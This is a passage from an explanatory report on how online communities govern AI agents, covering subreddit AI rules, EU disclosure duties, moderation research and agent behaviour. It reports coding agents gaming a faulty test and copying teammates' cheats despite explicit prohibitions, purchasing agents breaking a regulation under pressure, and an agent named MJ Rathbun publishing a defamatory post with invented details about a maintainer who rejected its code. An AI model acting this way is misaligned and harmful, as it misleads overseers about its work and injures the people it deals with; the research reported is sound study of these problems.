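The r/changemyview rule is one of a growing number. Lloyd and colleagues collected the published rules of English-language subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. Because there were too many to read, they had a language model pick out the rules about AI, after refining its instructions until it agreed closely with human coders. Of the 227,737 subreddits in both collections, the share with an AI rule rose from 0.6% to 1.2%. Among the largest 1% it rose from 8.4% to 17.1%. (The 20% that the earlier interview study gave for the largest subreddits came from a separate count.)

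About 55% of the AI rules banned AI outright. Another 24% banned it with exceptions, such as fan art that a person had substantially edited, and 18% required disclosure, for instance by naming the AI service in the post's title. Some rules fell into more than one group. Where rules gave a reason, it was most often low quality, inauthenticity or low effort. Fewer than 1% mentioned inaccuracy.

Subreddits about art and celebrities were the most likely to have AI rules, and those for social support were among the less likely. Support groups without such rules may still oppose AI. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that communities tend to write a rule after an incident exposes a disagreement, so a group whose members already agree may never write one. The study also covered only each subreddit's official list of rules, so it missed any that moderators had put in a pinned post or a wiki.

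When the study was done, Reddit had left the decision to each subreddit. An operator whose agent posts in twenty subreddits may therefore face twenty different policies, and an unlabelled comment that is acceptable in one subreddit can be grounds for a ban in another.

### Disclosure duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act makes some disclosure a legal duty. Its Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, and a late amendment postponed only a few of its obligations, according to the Morgan Lewis law firm note *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). The duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, so it is the closest match to an agent's operator.

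| Duty | Who has it | Applies since |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Label deepfakes, and published AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

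The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the first duty to agents that can interact with people, and list bots on social networks among the examples. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If the provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will interact with people, it must design the agent to disclose itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. The agent must also disclose that it is artificial whenever someone asks. Neither a notice in the terms and conditions nor a vague label such as "assistant" is enough. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

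The second duty could make detection more reliable. A detector that looks for a provider's mark doesn't have to rely on writing style, so it should rarely flag a person who merely writes formally. Providers must also make a means of detecting the mark available. However, the guidelines only require marks to be as robust as technically feasible, and Lloyd and colleagues point out that images may be easier to watermark robustly than text.

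Several exceptions matter for online communities. The deployer's duty to label doesn't cover people using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist whose agent posts about politics doesn't have to label the posts. It also doesn't cover text that a person has properly reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. The Act doesn't apply to systems built and used solely for scientific research, so an experiment like the one on r/changemyview might be exempt from Article 50, although the guidelines state that research ethics still apply.

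Free and open-source AI systems have to comply, but free components that are not themselves AI systems do not. It isn't obvious whether OpenClaw is a system or a component, since its users supply the language model.

A platform that only hosts other people's posts is not a deployer. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve labels and help people detect AI content, but the Act doesn't require them to. Anyone who believes a provider or deployer has broken Article 50 can complain to the national authority. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

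### Whether disclosure rules bind only the honest

A common objection to all such rules is that only honest operators obey them, since anyone whose plan depends on concealment will ignore them. The Zurich researchers knew the rule but broke it because disclosure would have made their study unfeasible. A spammer or a political campaign would reason the same way, and would have no ethics committee advising against it.

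When some AI accounts disclose what they are, the remaining accounts become harder to judge. If 300 of the 500 AI posts in the earlier example are labelled, moderators save time because they no longer have to investigate those posts. But the detector now has only 200 AI posts to find among 9,700 unlabelled ones, and it produces 180 correct flags and the same 475 false ones. The share of correct flags falls from 49% to 27%.

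Defenders of disclosure rules reply that the rules make concealment itself a breach. Without such a rule, moderators have to show that a post is false, abusive or spam. The Zurich comments would often have been allowed under that standard, since a researcher had screened each one for harm and many readers found them convincing. With the rule, the moderators could ask for sanctions after showing only that AI had written the comments and that the accounts had hidden it.

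The reply is correct but incomplete, because someone still has to discover the concealment. The r/changemyview moderators learned of it because the researchers told them. Without such an admission, the strength of the deterrent depends on the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. A spammer who risks a $5 account and expects a one in ten chance of detection faces an expected loss of 50 cents, while a company that sees a one in a thousand chance of a €15 million fine faces an expected loss of €15,000. The rule therefore most strongly deters operators who have a reputation, money or a career to lose, including some who are willing to deceive. The Zurich team lost its publication and its leader received a warning, whereas an anonymous operator would have lost only 13 accounts.

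More operators will also be honest under a rule that allows labelled agents than under an outright ban, which is what most AI rules on Reddit impose. Under a ban, labelling an agent gets it removed, so an operator who wants to keep it there has to hide that it is an agent.

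## How members learn norms and correct each other

An AI agent that stays in a community, openly or not, has to learn its norms, which are the expectations members share about how to behave, whether or not anyone has written them down. Norms don't always match the written rules that moderators can point to. If a subreddit forbids memes but its members post and enjoy them anyway, the rule is not a norm. If members turn cold towards people who take advice without saying thanks, they share a norm that no rule mentions. Norms also differ from habits, which are things people regularly do but don't expect of one another. For example, most members may post in the evening, but nobody minds if someone posts in the morning.

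Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what people do, from injunctive norms, which concern what people approve of. The two can conflict. If a notice forbids jokes but the thread below it is full of them, a newcomer learns that the moderators disapprove of jokes and that members make them anyway.

Norms also differ in how widely people share them. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, studied norm violations on Reddit at three scales. Macro norms hold across most of the site, meso norms in some groups of subreddits, and micro norms in a single subreddit. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, summarise this research as finding some shared expectations and a long tail of local ones. On r/relationshipadvice, for example, a post must give the age and gender of both people in a set format, such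 as "I [24M]". A language model has probably absorbed the most widely shared norms from its training text. It is more likely to get the local ones wrong, so a community would have to teach it those.

### Teaching people the rules

The best evidence that stating a rule changes behaviour comes from r/science, which had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators in 2016. Matias (2016), in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, describes a 29-day field experiment he ran there with the moderators and published in full in 2019. Software put a notice at the top of randomly chosen discussions. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the notice warned that jokes, memes, medical advice and abusive or off-topic comments would be removed, and gave the number of moderators. The moderators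 altered their own view of the subreddit so that they couldn't see which discussions had the notice, since knowing might have affected their decisions.

The experiment covered 2,190 discussions of journal articles and 18,264 comments by newcomers. Without the notice, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of complying, which here means that moderators left the comment up. The notice raised this chance by about 8 percentage points and increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average. If both averages held in the same discussion, 100 newcomer comments with about 48 removals would become 170 comments with about 67 removals. The notice could therefore give moderators more comments to remove even while improving newcomers' behaviour.

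Matias could only observe people who commented, so he couldn't tell whether the notice led the same people to behave better or attracted more careful people and put off others. The difference matters for agents because an agent that posts on a schedule will post with or without the notice. The effect also varied with the setting. In a first analysis of the data, Matias (2016) found that posting rules cut newcomer comments by 65.5% in question-and-answer sessions with scientists. There were only 24 of these sessions, he hadn't planned the comparison, and the notice there was longer and worded differently.

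Messages about norms can also fail. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, tested seven messages, including statements of descriptive and injunctive norms, on 4,081 people using a simulated newsfeed. None of them significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. Participants saw the message when they entered the platform, whereas the r/science message appeared directly above the comments and moderators enforced it. Either difference could explain why only the r/science message worked.

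Reddit's Post Guidance feature checks a post against moderators' rules while the user is still writing it. On r/AskReddit, for example, moderators can require every title to end in a question mark, and the software shows the user a message and blocks the post until the title complies. In an experiment across 33 subreddits, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues randomly assigned 97,616 people who started a post to have the feature or not, and tracked each person for 28 days.

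People with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts, but the number still up after 72 hours was 5.8% higher. AutoModerator removals fell by 34.9% and reports by 9.4%, while removals by human moderators didn't change significantly. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting authors fix mistakes that simple software would otherwise have caught after they posted. The feature helped veterans about as much as newcomers. Since veterans should have less to learn, this suggests that it works less by teaching norms than by reminding people at the right moment.

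After a post is removed, a removal explanation tells its author which rule it broke. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver and colleagues (2019) studied what Reddit users did after receiving one, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues summarise the finding as an improvement in later behaviour. It is less clear whether onlookers learn anything. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite work suggesting that public explanations may improve onlookers' behaviour too, but *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (Lambert, Mok and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which explanations did not reduce the rate at which onlookers had posts removed. It also notes that onlookers may never have seen the post in question.

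Lambert and colleagues add that praise can show people what to do, which punishment doesn't. They cite evidence that even anonymous upvotes led Reddit members to contribute better content and break norms less often.

### Four premises for teaching an agent

The argument that these methods will also work on AI agents depends on four premises:

1. The agent reads the rule.
2. It keeps the rule in memory until the rule applies.
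3. It gives the rule weight even when its operator's instructions pull the other way.
4. It returns when another member challenges it, and so learns what the written rules leave out.

If all of these conditions hold, posted rules, explanations and criticism from other members should influence an agent much as they influence a person. Some methods require fewer of them. For example, Post Guidance can block a post regardless of the agent's memory or goals, provided the agent's posts go through the same check as everyone else's.

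An agent reads a notice posted above a discussion only if its software fetches the notice along with the comments. A rule that does reach the model usually affects its behavior. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a purchasing assistant at a simulated company. The assistant was instructed to keep costs down, but its instructions also included an environmental regulation that required certified vendors for purchases over $1,000. For an order of toner, the cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the regulation was worded as a requirement and there was no other pressure, ten of the twelve models complied every time, and the other two complied in 96% and 83% of trials.

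Agents may not retain what they learn, because a new session starts with only what the software has saved. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how long a bad example influences agents. Agents worked on a programming problem after seeing a teammate get away with cheating, and then on a second problem with no cheat in view. When both problems were in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no cheat on the first. In a separate experiment, where a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the corresponding figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the influence was lost with the conversation, and the effect of a moderator's explanation might be lost too.

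The premise about weight held for some models and failed for others. Okamoto and colleagues also found that their purchasing assistants complied much less often when a manager authorised exceptions, when the assistant learned how other agents had fared, or when an employee pleaded a deadline. Under identical conditions, overall compliance ranged from 43.5% for one model to 89.5% for another. Wording also mattered. When the instructions said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, Qwen 3.5 Flash still complied every time, but GLM 4.7 Flash did so in 19% of trials. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule, so these models were aware of it but gave it too little weight.

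An agent is probably less likely to follow a subreddit's rule than that regulation. The regulation was in the agent's instructions, as a note from the company's legal department, while a subreddit's rule is text on a web page by people the operator may never have heard of. Moderators can't edit the operator's instructions, but they can choose how to word their rules. On this evidence, "Do not post AI-written text" should work better than "This is a community for human writing".

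### Challenges on Moltbook and Reddit

The fourth premise, that an agent returns when challenged, has been tested most directly. In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, with Reddit. They measured how often comments reply to other comments, how often a challenge gets an answer, and how often a challenge leads to a correction that the rest of the thread can see.

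The Moltbook data came from the site's first three weeks. The Reddit comments came from 2018 to 2021, before chatbots were likely to have written many of them. Zhang and colleagues matched five submolts to subreddits on similar subjects. They chose submolts with enough replies between commenters to analyse, and left out any where five accounts wrote more than half of those replies.

| Submolt and subreddit | Comments replying to a comment: Moltbook | Reddit | Challenged author returned: Moltbook | Reddit |
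|---|---|---|---|---|
| philosophy, r/philosophy | 6.9% | 75.6% | 1.6% | 50.4% |
| ponderings, r/Showerthoughts | 5.1% | 48.1% | 1.5% | 35.0% |
| todayilearned, r/todayilearned | 4.4% | 75.8% | 1.0% | 35.4% |
| ai, r/science | 7.7% | 71.4% | 1.1% | 32.0% |
| builds, r/buildapc | 7.8% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 51.4% |
| Average | 6.4% | 66.3% | 1.2% | 40.9% |

Software searched for challenges using phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong". It searched for repairs, meaning attempts to clarify, correct or support the original claim, using phrases such as "I meant" and "you're right". Someone replied to 58.8% of challenges on Reddit and 1.8% on Moltbook. The challenged author replied directly with a detectable repair in 2.6% of cases on Reddit and none on Moltbook. Longer exchanges followed 38.5% of challenges on Reddit and fewer than 0.1% on Moltbook.

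A search for set phrases misses many repairs, so Zhang and colleagues also used two language models to check the exchanges for substantive repairs. GPT-5.4 found them in 47.4% of a sample of 500 Reddit cases and 2.4% of 1,005 Moltbook cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found repairs in 22.2% and 1.5%, respectively. A human annotator found repairs in four of the 55 Moltbook cases they read. GPT-5.4's rate for Reddit was about twice Claude's, but with both models the Reddit rate was roughly 15 to 20 times the Moltbook rate.

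The search also flagged comments that weren't challenges, especially on Moltbook. GPT-5.4 classified 66% of the flagged Reddit comments it checked as challenges, but only 22% of those from Moltbook. The paper's example of an unanswered Moltbook challenge reads more like agreement, and the search may have flagged it because it contains the word "stop". If none of the false alarms received a reply, the reply rates for real challenges would be about 89% on Reddit and 8% on Moltbook. Reddit's rate would then be 11 times as high as Moltbook's, instead of 33 times.

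The gap isn't due to Moltbook being new. When Zhang and colleagues used only each subreddit's first six months, 56.3% of comments were still replies to other comments, and challenged authors still returned in 39.6% of cases. The gap also remained when they dropped any one of the five pairs, used a stricter list of phrases or allowed more time for a repair.

Within the same Reddit threads, authors returned after 43.5% of challenges and 37.4% of other replies at a similar depth. Being challenged added only about six percentage points, so most of the difference from Moltbook is that people on Reddit return to conversations more often in general. On Moltbook, agents rarely returned after any kind of reply. Chen and colleagues found much the same across 1.55 million Moltbook comments, 93% of which responded independently to a post instead of joining a threaded dialogue.

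The few agents that returned after a challenge often answered well. In a stricter sample of 100 Moltbook challenges, only nine had any further discussion, and GPT-5.4 judged that five of the nine contained a substantive repair.

To find out why repairs were so rare, Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled test on four language models. Each model received one of five claims, played its author, and replied after someone challenged the claim. The researchers varied whether the model could see the challenge, whether it received a notification, and whether its instructions mentioned a continuing conversation. Seeing the challenge raised the share of replies with repair phrases in every model, by between 7 and 42 percentage points. GPT-5.4 used such phrases in 40.9% of replies when it saw the challenge and 7.8% when it knew only that a reply existed. To check whether extra text alone made the difference,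 the researchers also tried a neutral comment on the same topic, and the rate was 7.3%. Notifications had a smaller effect, which was slightly negative for one model.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of the problem comes from how the platform and software present replies, not from what the models can write. The test only partly supports this. Every model had to write a reply, so the test shows what an agent does once its software has brought it back to a conversation, but not what would bring it back. The test also counted phrases such as "fair point", which a model can write without correcting anything.

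They also stress that they describe one deployment over three weeks, not AI agents in general. An agent on Reddit or Wikipedia may have software that shows it every reply. TomWikiAssist, for example, answered when Wikipedia editors asked whether it was an AI. Moderators can test this premise for a particular agent by asking it a question, although silence might mean only that its software never delivered the question.

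### Gossip and agreement

Members also enforce norms by gossiping about people who aren't present, which spreads reputations and shows listeners what the group disapproves of. Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026), in *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, compared 1,500 random posts from Moltbook with 1,500 from PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board used by people. They counted a post as gossip if it passed judgement on an absent third party. Excluding talk about human celebrities, gossip made up 13.8% of posts on PTT and 2.3% on Moltbook. The Moltbook figure rose to 5.3% when they also excluded its automated cryptocurrency posts.

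The agents' gossip was mostly about other agents, and other agents seldom disputed it. Someone challenged the original poster's judgement in 21.3% of Moltbook gossip threads with replies, compared with 65.1% on PTT. When an early reply agreed with the poster, no challenge followed in 83.6% of Moltbook threads, compared with 44.7% on PTT.

A language model did the coding, and human annotators often disagreed with it. Hua and colleagues still found a difference between threads after correcting for the model's errors, though the size of the difference ranged from 1.5 to 3.6 times. The platforms also differ in language and subject, since nearly all the personal gossip on PTT was about partners and former partners.

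Moltbook's agents express norms. Chen and colleagues found them using "LinkedIn Molty" as an insult for accounts that posted generic, inauthentic content. But the first reply usually ends the discussion, so an unfair accusation is as likely to go unchallenged as a fair one.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also learn from one another without discussion. Vaid used 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents in all, to study how cheating spreads. These included the two tests of memory described earlier. Each agent had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test accepted only a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

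When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code. Software labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the tests. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Every agent's instructions prohibited cheating throughout.

Vaid compares this with research on descriptive norms, which found that people break rules more often after seeing signs that others have broken one. In the experiments, the instructions told agents what they ought to do, the teammate's code showed what others did, and the label seemed to show that the group approved. To separate the effect of the example from that of the approval, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only the accompanying record. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from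 96% to 68%.

Approval can't be the whole explanation, because most agents copied the cheat even when the record labelled it "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. The record also showed agents a working method for passing a test that honest code always failed. This is less of a complication in the human studies, because people already know how to drop litter. Seeing a method matters less for most forum misconduct, since an agent needs no example to post an insult, but it could matter for a trick that gets spam past a filter.

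The tendency to copy cheating varied widely between models. Vaid ran most of the experiments on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and repeated the main comparison on others. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A community therefore needs to know which models its agents run on before it can predict whether they will copy bad behaviour.

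Correction by other agents worked better here than on Moltbook, perhaps because the software put their messages where teammates would read them. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were less effective after the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, when 82% of agents still cheated.

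Vaid also placed one agent that persistently cheated in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. After three more rounds, 30% of agents were cheating in networks where honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% in networks where honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the behaviour did not become a lasting norm.

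These results come from programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. If forum agents respond similarly, a rule-breaking post that stays up with many upvotes would be a more harmful example than one that nobody has approved. A visible label saying that the post broke the rules would offer only partial protection. Deleting the post would also remove the example, but Vaid didn't test whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops others from copying it.

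## What removals and bans change

Deleting a rule-breaking post removes a bad example, and it also costs the author something. A sanction is a cost that moderators impose for breaking a rule, such as a warning, a removal or a ban. It can change later behaviour in four ways:

- Incapacitation means that the account cannot post, whatever its owner wants.
- Deterrence means that the owner could break the rule again but chooses not to, for fear of another sanction. Criminologists call this specific deterrence. General deterrence is the effect on people who see someone else punished.
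- Instruction means that the owner learns what the rule is, and might then follow it even if nobody were enforcing it.
- Displacement means that the owner takes the same behaviour to another subreddit or site.

If insults fall after a ban, a moderator can't tell from the drop alone whether incapacitation, deterrence or instruction caused it. The difference matters for AI agents because incapacitation works on any account, while deterrence and instruction only work if something remembers the sanction.

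### Graduated sanctions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she observed that the lasting ones usually had what she called graduated sanctions, with a small penalty for a first offence and larger ones for repeated or serious offences. A small fine shows the offender that somebody noticed and reassures the neighbours that cheats get caught. A heavy fine for an honest mistake, or for something done in an emergency, can leave a person resentful and less willing to cooperate.

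Many online communities warn people before temporarily suspending them. On r/changemyview, a removed comment counts as a formal warning, which the author can appeal, and a third removal within six months brings a temporary ban. Facebook warns someone the first time it deletes one of their comments for inciting violence, and suspends them from posting for a day if it deletes another soon afterwards. Researchers have studied the effects of removals on both sites.

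### Removing posts

*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan et al., 2019) tests whether removing a comment improves its author's later behaviour. It uses records of all 22,788 comments that r/changemyview's moderators removed between January 2015 and March 2018. Comparing people's behaviour before and after a removal isn't enough, because someone who posts an insult at the height of an argument may calm down anyway.

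The researchers used the moderators' delays, which exceeded two hours in about 40% of cases. Suppose Ann and Ben both post insults at noon. Moderators remove Ann's at 3:00 and Ben's at 3:20, and both keep commenting in the meantime. Between 3:00 and 3:20, only Ann has had her insult removed. If both behave better in those 20 minutes than they did just before 3:00, they have probably just calmed down. If only Ann does, the removal is the more likely cause.

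People in Ann's position were less likely to break a rule in their next comment, and those in Ben's position showed no similar improvement. This held in the discussion where the removal happened (1,139 matched cases) and in other discussions (775 cases). The researchers found no sign that removals reduced swearing or made people more persuasive.

These commenters could still post, so incapacitation can't explain the result. It must come from deterrence, instruction or both, and the study can't separate the two, because the moderator's reply usually named the rule and a ban might follow. The study covers only the first comment people made if they came back after a removal. People whose comments were removed left the subreddit somewhat more often than other members, and the data don't show where they went.

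Facebook's removals are automatic. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, analysed 412 million comments on posts by US adults from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment on how likely it was to break the rule against violence and incitement. Facebook hid a comment from the default view if its score passed one threshold, and deleted it and warned the author if the score passed a higher one. Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, so comparing what their authors did next comes close to an experiment.

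The score alone didn't determine whether a comment was deleted, since a user's report could also get it deleted. The researchers therefore divided the jump in later behaviour at the threshold by the jump in the chance of deletion. For example, if users whose comments scored just above the threshold had 0.05 fewer violations in the next week than those just below it, and their comments were 50 percentage points more likely to be deleted, the estimated effect of a deletion would be 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1 fewer violations.

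The table gives the estimates for first-time offenders. Violations here are later comments that Facebook hid or deleted.

| Period after the deletion | Change in comments and posts | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −4.6 | −0.12 |
| 14 days | −5.7 | −0.14 |
| 21 days | −4.0 (not significant) | −0.20 |
| 28 days | −2.0 (not significant) | −0.19 |

Commenters just below the threshold averaged 13 comments and 0.23 violations in the first week. Deletion therefore roughly halved violations, partly because people commented about a third less. Violations per comment fell by only about a quarter. Over four weeks, the drop in commenting was no longer clear, but the drop in violations remained, which suggests that people came back and behaved better.

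For repeat offenders, the researchers excluded the day of suspension from the count, which removes the effect of incapacitation. Violations still fell by 0.28 over 28 days. As on r/changemyview, the remaining effect is due to deterrence, instruction or both. The researchers didn't track users on other sites.

Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on its author. This may be because Facebook sends a warning when it deletes a comment but not when it hides one. However, hiding also applies to comments with lower scores, so the effects of hiding and deletion aren't directly comparable.

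Deletion also improved other people's behaviour in the thread. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, they committed 0.88 fewer violations afterwards. Facebook doesn't show other users that it has deleted anything, so they can't have learned from the sanction or feared one themselves. They had one less provocation to answer. For people, at least, removing a bad example seems to help even when others don't know it was removed.

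There is less evidence that punishing one user deters others. Srinivasan and colleagues describe an earlier study of the streaming site Twitch, in which spam increased even after moderators banned a spammer, though by much less than when they didn't ban the spammer.

### Banning people and communities

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, found that Wikipedia editors who had been blocked were much more likely to leave, especially in their first months. They were also more likely to break rules later. The study doesn't show that blocks caused either outcome, since the blocked editors were probably more troublesome or less committed to begin with.

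Studies of bans on whole communities have better comparison groups. In June 2015 Reddit began closing subreddits for harassment. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) examines r/fatpeoplehate, which ridiculed overweight people, and a smaller subreddit devoted to racism against Black Americans. The researchers matched each of 25,558 regular members with a similar user who posted in related subreddits that stayed open. The members could still post elsewhere on Reddit from the same accounts.

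After the bans, 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of matched users. For the racist subreddit, the figures were 19% and 16%. Among those who stayed, the gap in hate speech between members and matched users shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for the racist subreddit, as measured by lists of words typical of the two subreddits. Many members moved to other subreddits, but hate speech there didn't rise significantly. Members also set up replacements such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit closed some and the others died out within weeks.

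The fall of more than 80% probably overstates how much people changed. In *Can hate speech be banned online?*, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) point out that the earlier study counted posts inside the banned subreddits. Someone who used slurs only on r/fatpeoplehate would use fewer after it closed, even if they wrote the same way everywhere else. They studied the closure of about 2,000 subreddits in June 2020 and counted only comments made outside them. Affected users' comments contained about 20% fewer slurs, even relative to other people in the same discussions. The most active members of the closed subreddits also commented 10% more on the rest of Reddit.

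*The Great Ban* (2024), another study of the 2020 closures, reports that 15.6% of core users left Reddit. This doesn't show how many left because of the ban, since 10% to 16% of the matched users in the 2015 study stopped posting without a ban. A follow-up, *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024), found that average toxicity among those who remained fell by 4.1%, but about 5% of users became much more toxic. A ban can therefore reduce average toxicity and still leave moderators of other communities with a few users who are more toxic than before.

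None of these studies followed people who left Reddit. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) could do so for two communities because their leaders had set up new websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blamed women for their lack of a partner, in November 2017. In February 2020, it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. The study compared activity in the 120 days before and after each move.

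After the communities left Reddit, daily posts fell by 55% for The_Donald and 73% for Incels, and both attracted fewer newcomers. Posts per user rose because the most committed members were the ones who moved. But even among these members, the typical person with the same username on both sites posted about 43% less after leaving r/The_Donald and 31% less after leaving r/Incels. The_Donald also became more hostile. Among posts mentioning its favourite targets, such as Democrats, the share that software rated as toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42%. Incels showed no significant change. The study tracked each community's move to one known site, so it may have missed members who went elsewhere.

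### What a sanction reaches when the member is an agent

A person who writes a rule-breaking post also remembers the sanction and decides whether to come back. For an AI agent, these roles are split among the current session, the stored memory, the account, the operator and the company that developed the model. The table shows how each sanction can affect each of them.

| Target | Warning | Removal | Ban |
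|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Instruction, if the software shows it to the model | Little, unless the software reports it | Posting fails, and the model may try another site |
| Stored memory | Lasting instruction, if the agent saves it | The same, if the agent saves the reason | The agent may stop trying, or save a way round the ban |
| Account | An entry on its record | Loss of the post, and an entry on its record | Incapacitation |
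| Operator | Instruction and deterrence, if the operator reads it | The same | Deterrence if the account was valuable, or displacement |
| Developer | None, unless someone reports the agent | None, unless someone reports the agent | None, unless someone reports the agent |

A warning can influence the model during the current session, and a threat of a ban might too. Like a posted rule, either one stops having an effect when the session ends unless the agent saves it. If a moderator removes a post without sending a message, the model may never receive notice of it, because many agents have no reason to check whether their earlier posts are still up.

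A ban stops all activity from the account, regardless of how the model behaves or what is in its memory, although the operator may open another. It doesn't affect the agent's accounts on other sites. When The_Donald and Incels moved, they lost activity because moving takes effort and many members didn't bother. An agent already working on ten sites doesn't have to move when one bans it, and it keeps posting on the other nine as scheduled.

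The human evidence should apply most directly to operators, because they are people. But the people in those studies wrote the offending posts themselves and usually heard about the sanction, and an operator may have done neither. A warning that reaches an operator can achieve more than one sent to an ordinary member, because someone running 88 agents from the same instructions can correct all of them with one edit.

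A developer that received a report could cut off the operator's access to its model or train later models to behave differently. Cutting off access would not work if the operator had downloaded the model and ran it independently. An operator who loses access to one model can also switch to another.

Graduated sanctions also lose some of their value when an agent doesn't retain warnings between sessions. If moderators warn an agent on Monday and Wednesday, then ban it on Friday, and the agent saved nothing from either warning, the warnings only delayed the ban. An early warning is still useful if the operator might read it. If the agent behaves better in later sessions, the agent probably saved the warning or its operator saw it.

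### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its work. It happened on GitHub, where programmers share code and propose changes to each other's projects. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which changes to accept, so their job is much like a moderator's.

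The agent proposed its change on 10 February. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, the change replaced one function with an equivalent that took 24% to 36% less time in tests. Shambaugh closed the proposal. He explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four blog posts about the case, that AI-written code had been straining the maintainers and that matplotlib required a human who could show that they understood any new code. The task was also meant for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to make the change, so that a newcomer could learn from doing it.

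The agent replied on GitHub with a link to a post on its own blog and the line "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Willison, 2026). The post, about 1,100 words long, named Shambaugh in its title, called him insecure and accused him of protecting "his little fiefdom". It used his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, drew on personal information from elsewhere on the internet, and presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back". The agent later apologised on GitHub and on its blog, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept proposing changes to other projects.

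Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion. This is his impression of comments about himself, not a survey. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and withdrew the article. The maintainers eventually decided that the speed gain varied too much from one computer to another to be worth having, so they would have rejected the code whoever had submitted it.

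The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. They called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They said they had used models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent did. They gave it little guidance, and when it reported comments on its work, they usually told it to respond without asking them. They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. When the agent told them about the criticism, they replied only, "you should act more professional". They didn't explain why they left it running for six more days.

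The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" when it was right, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

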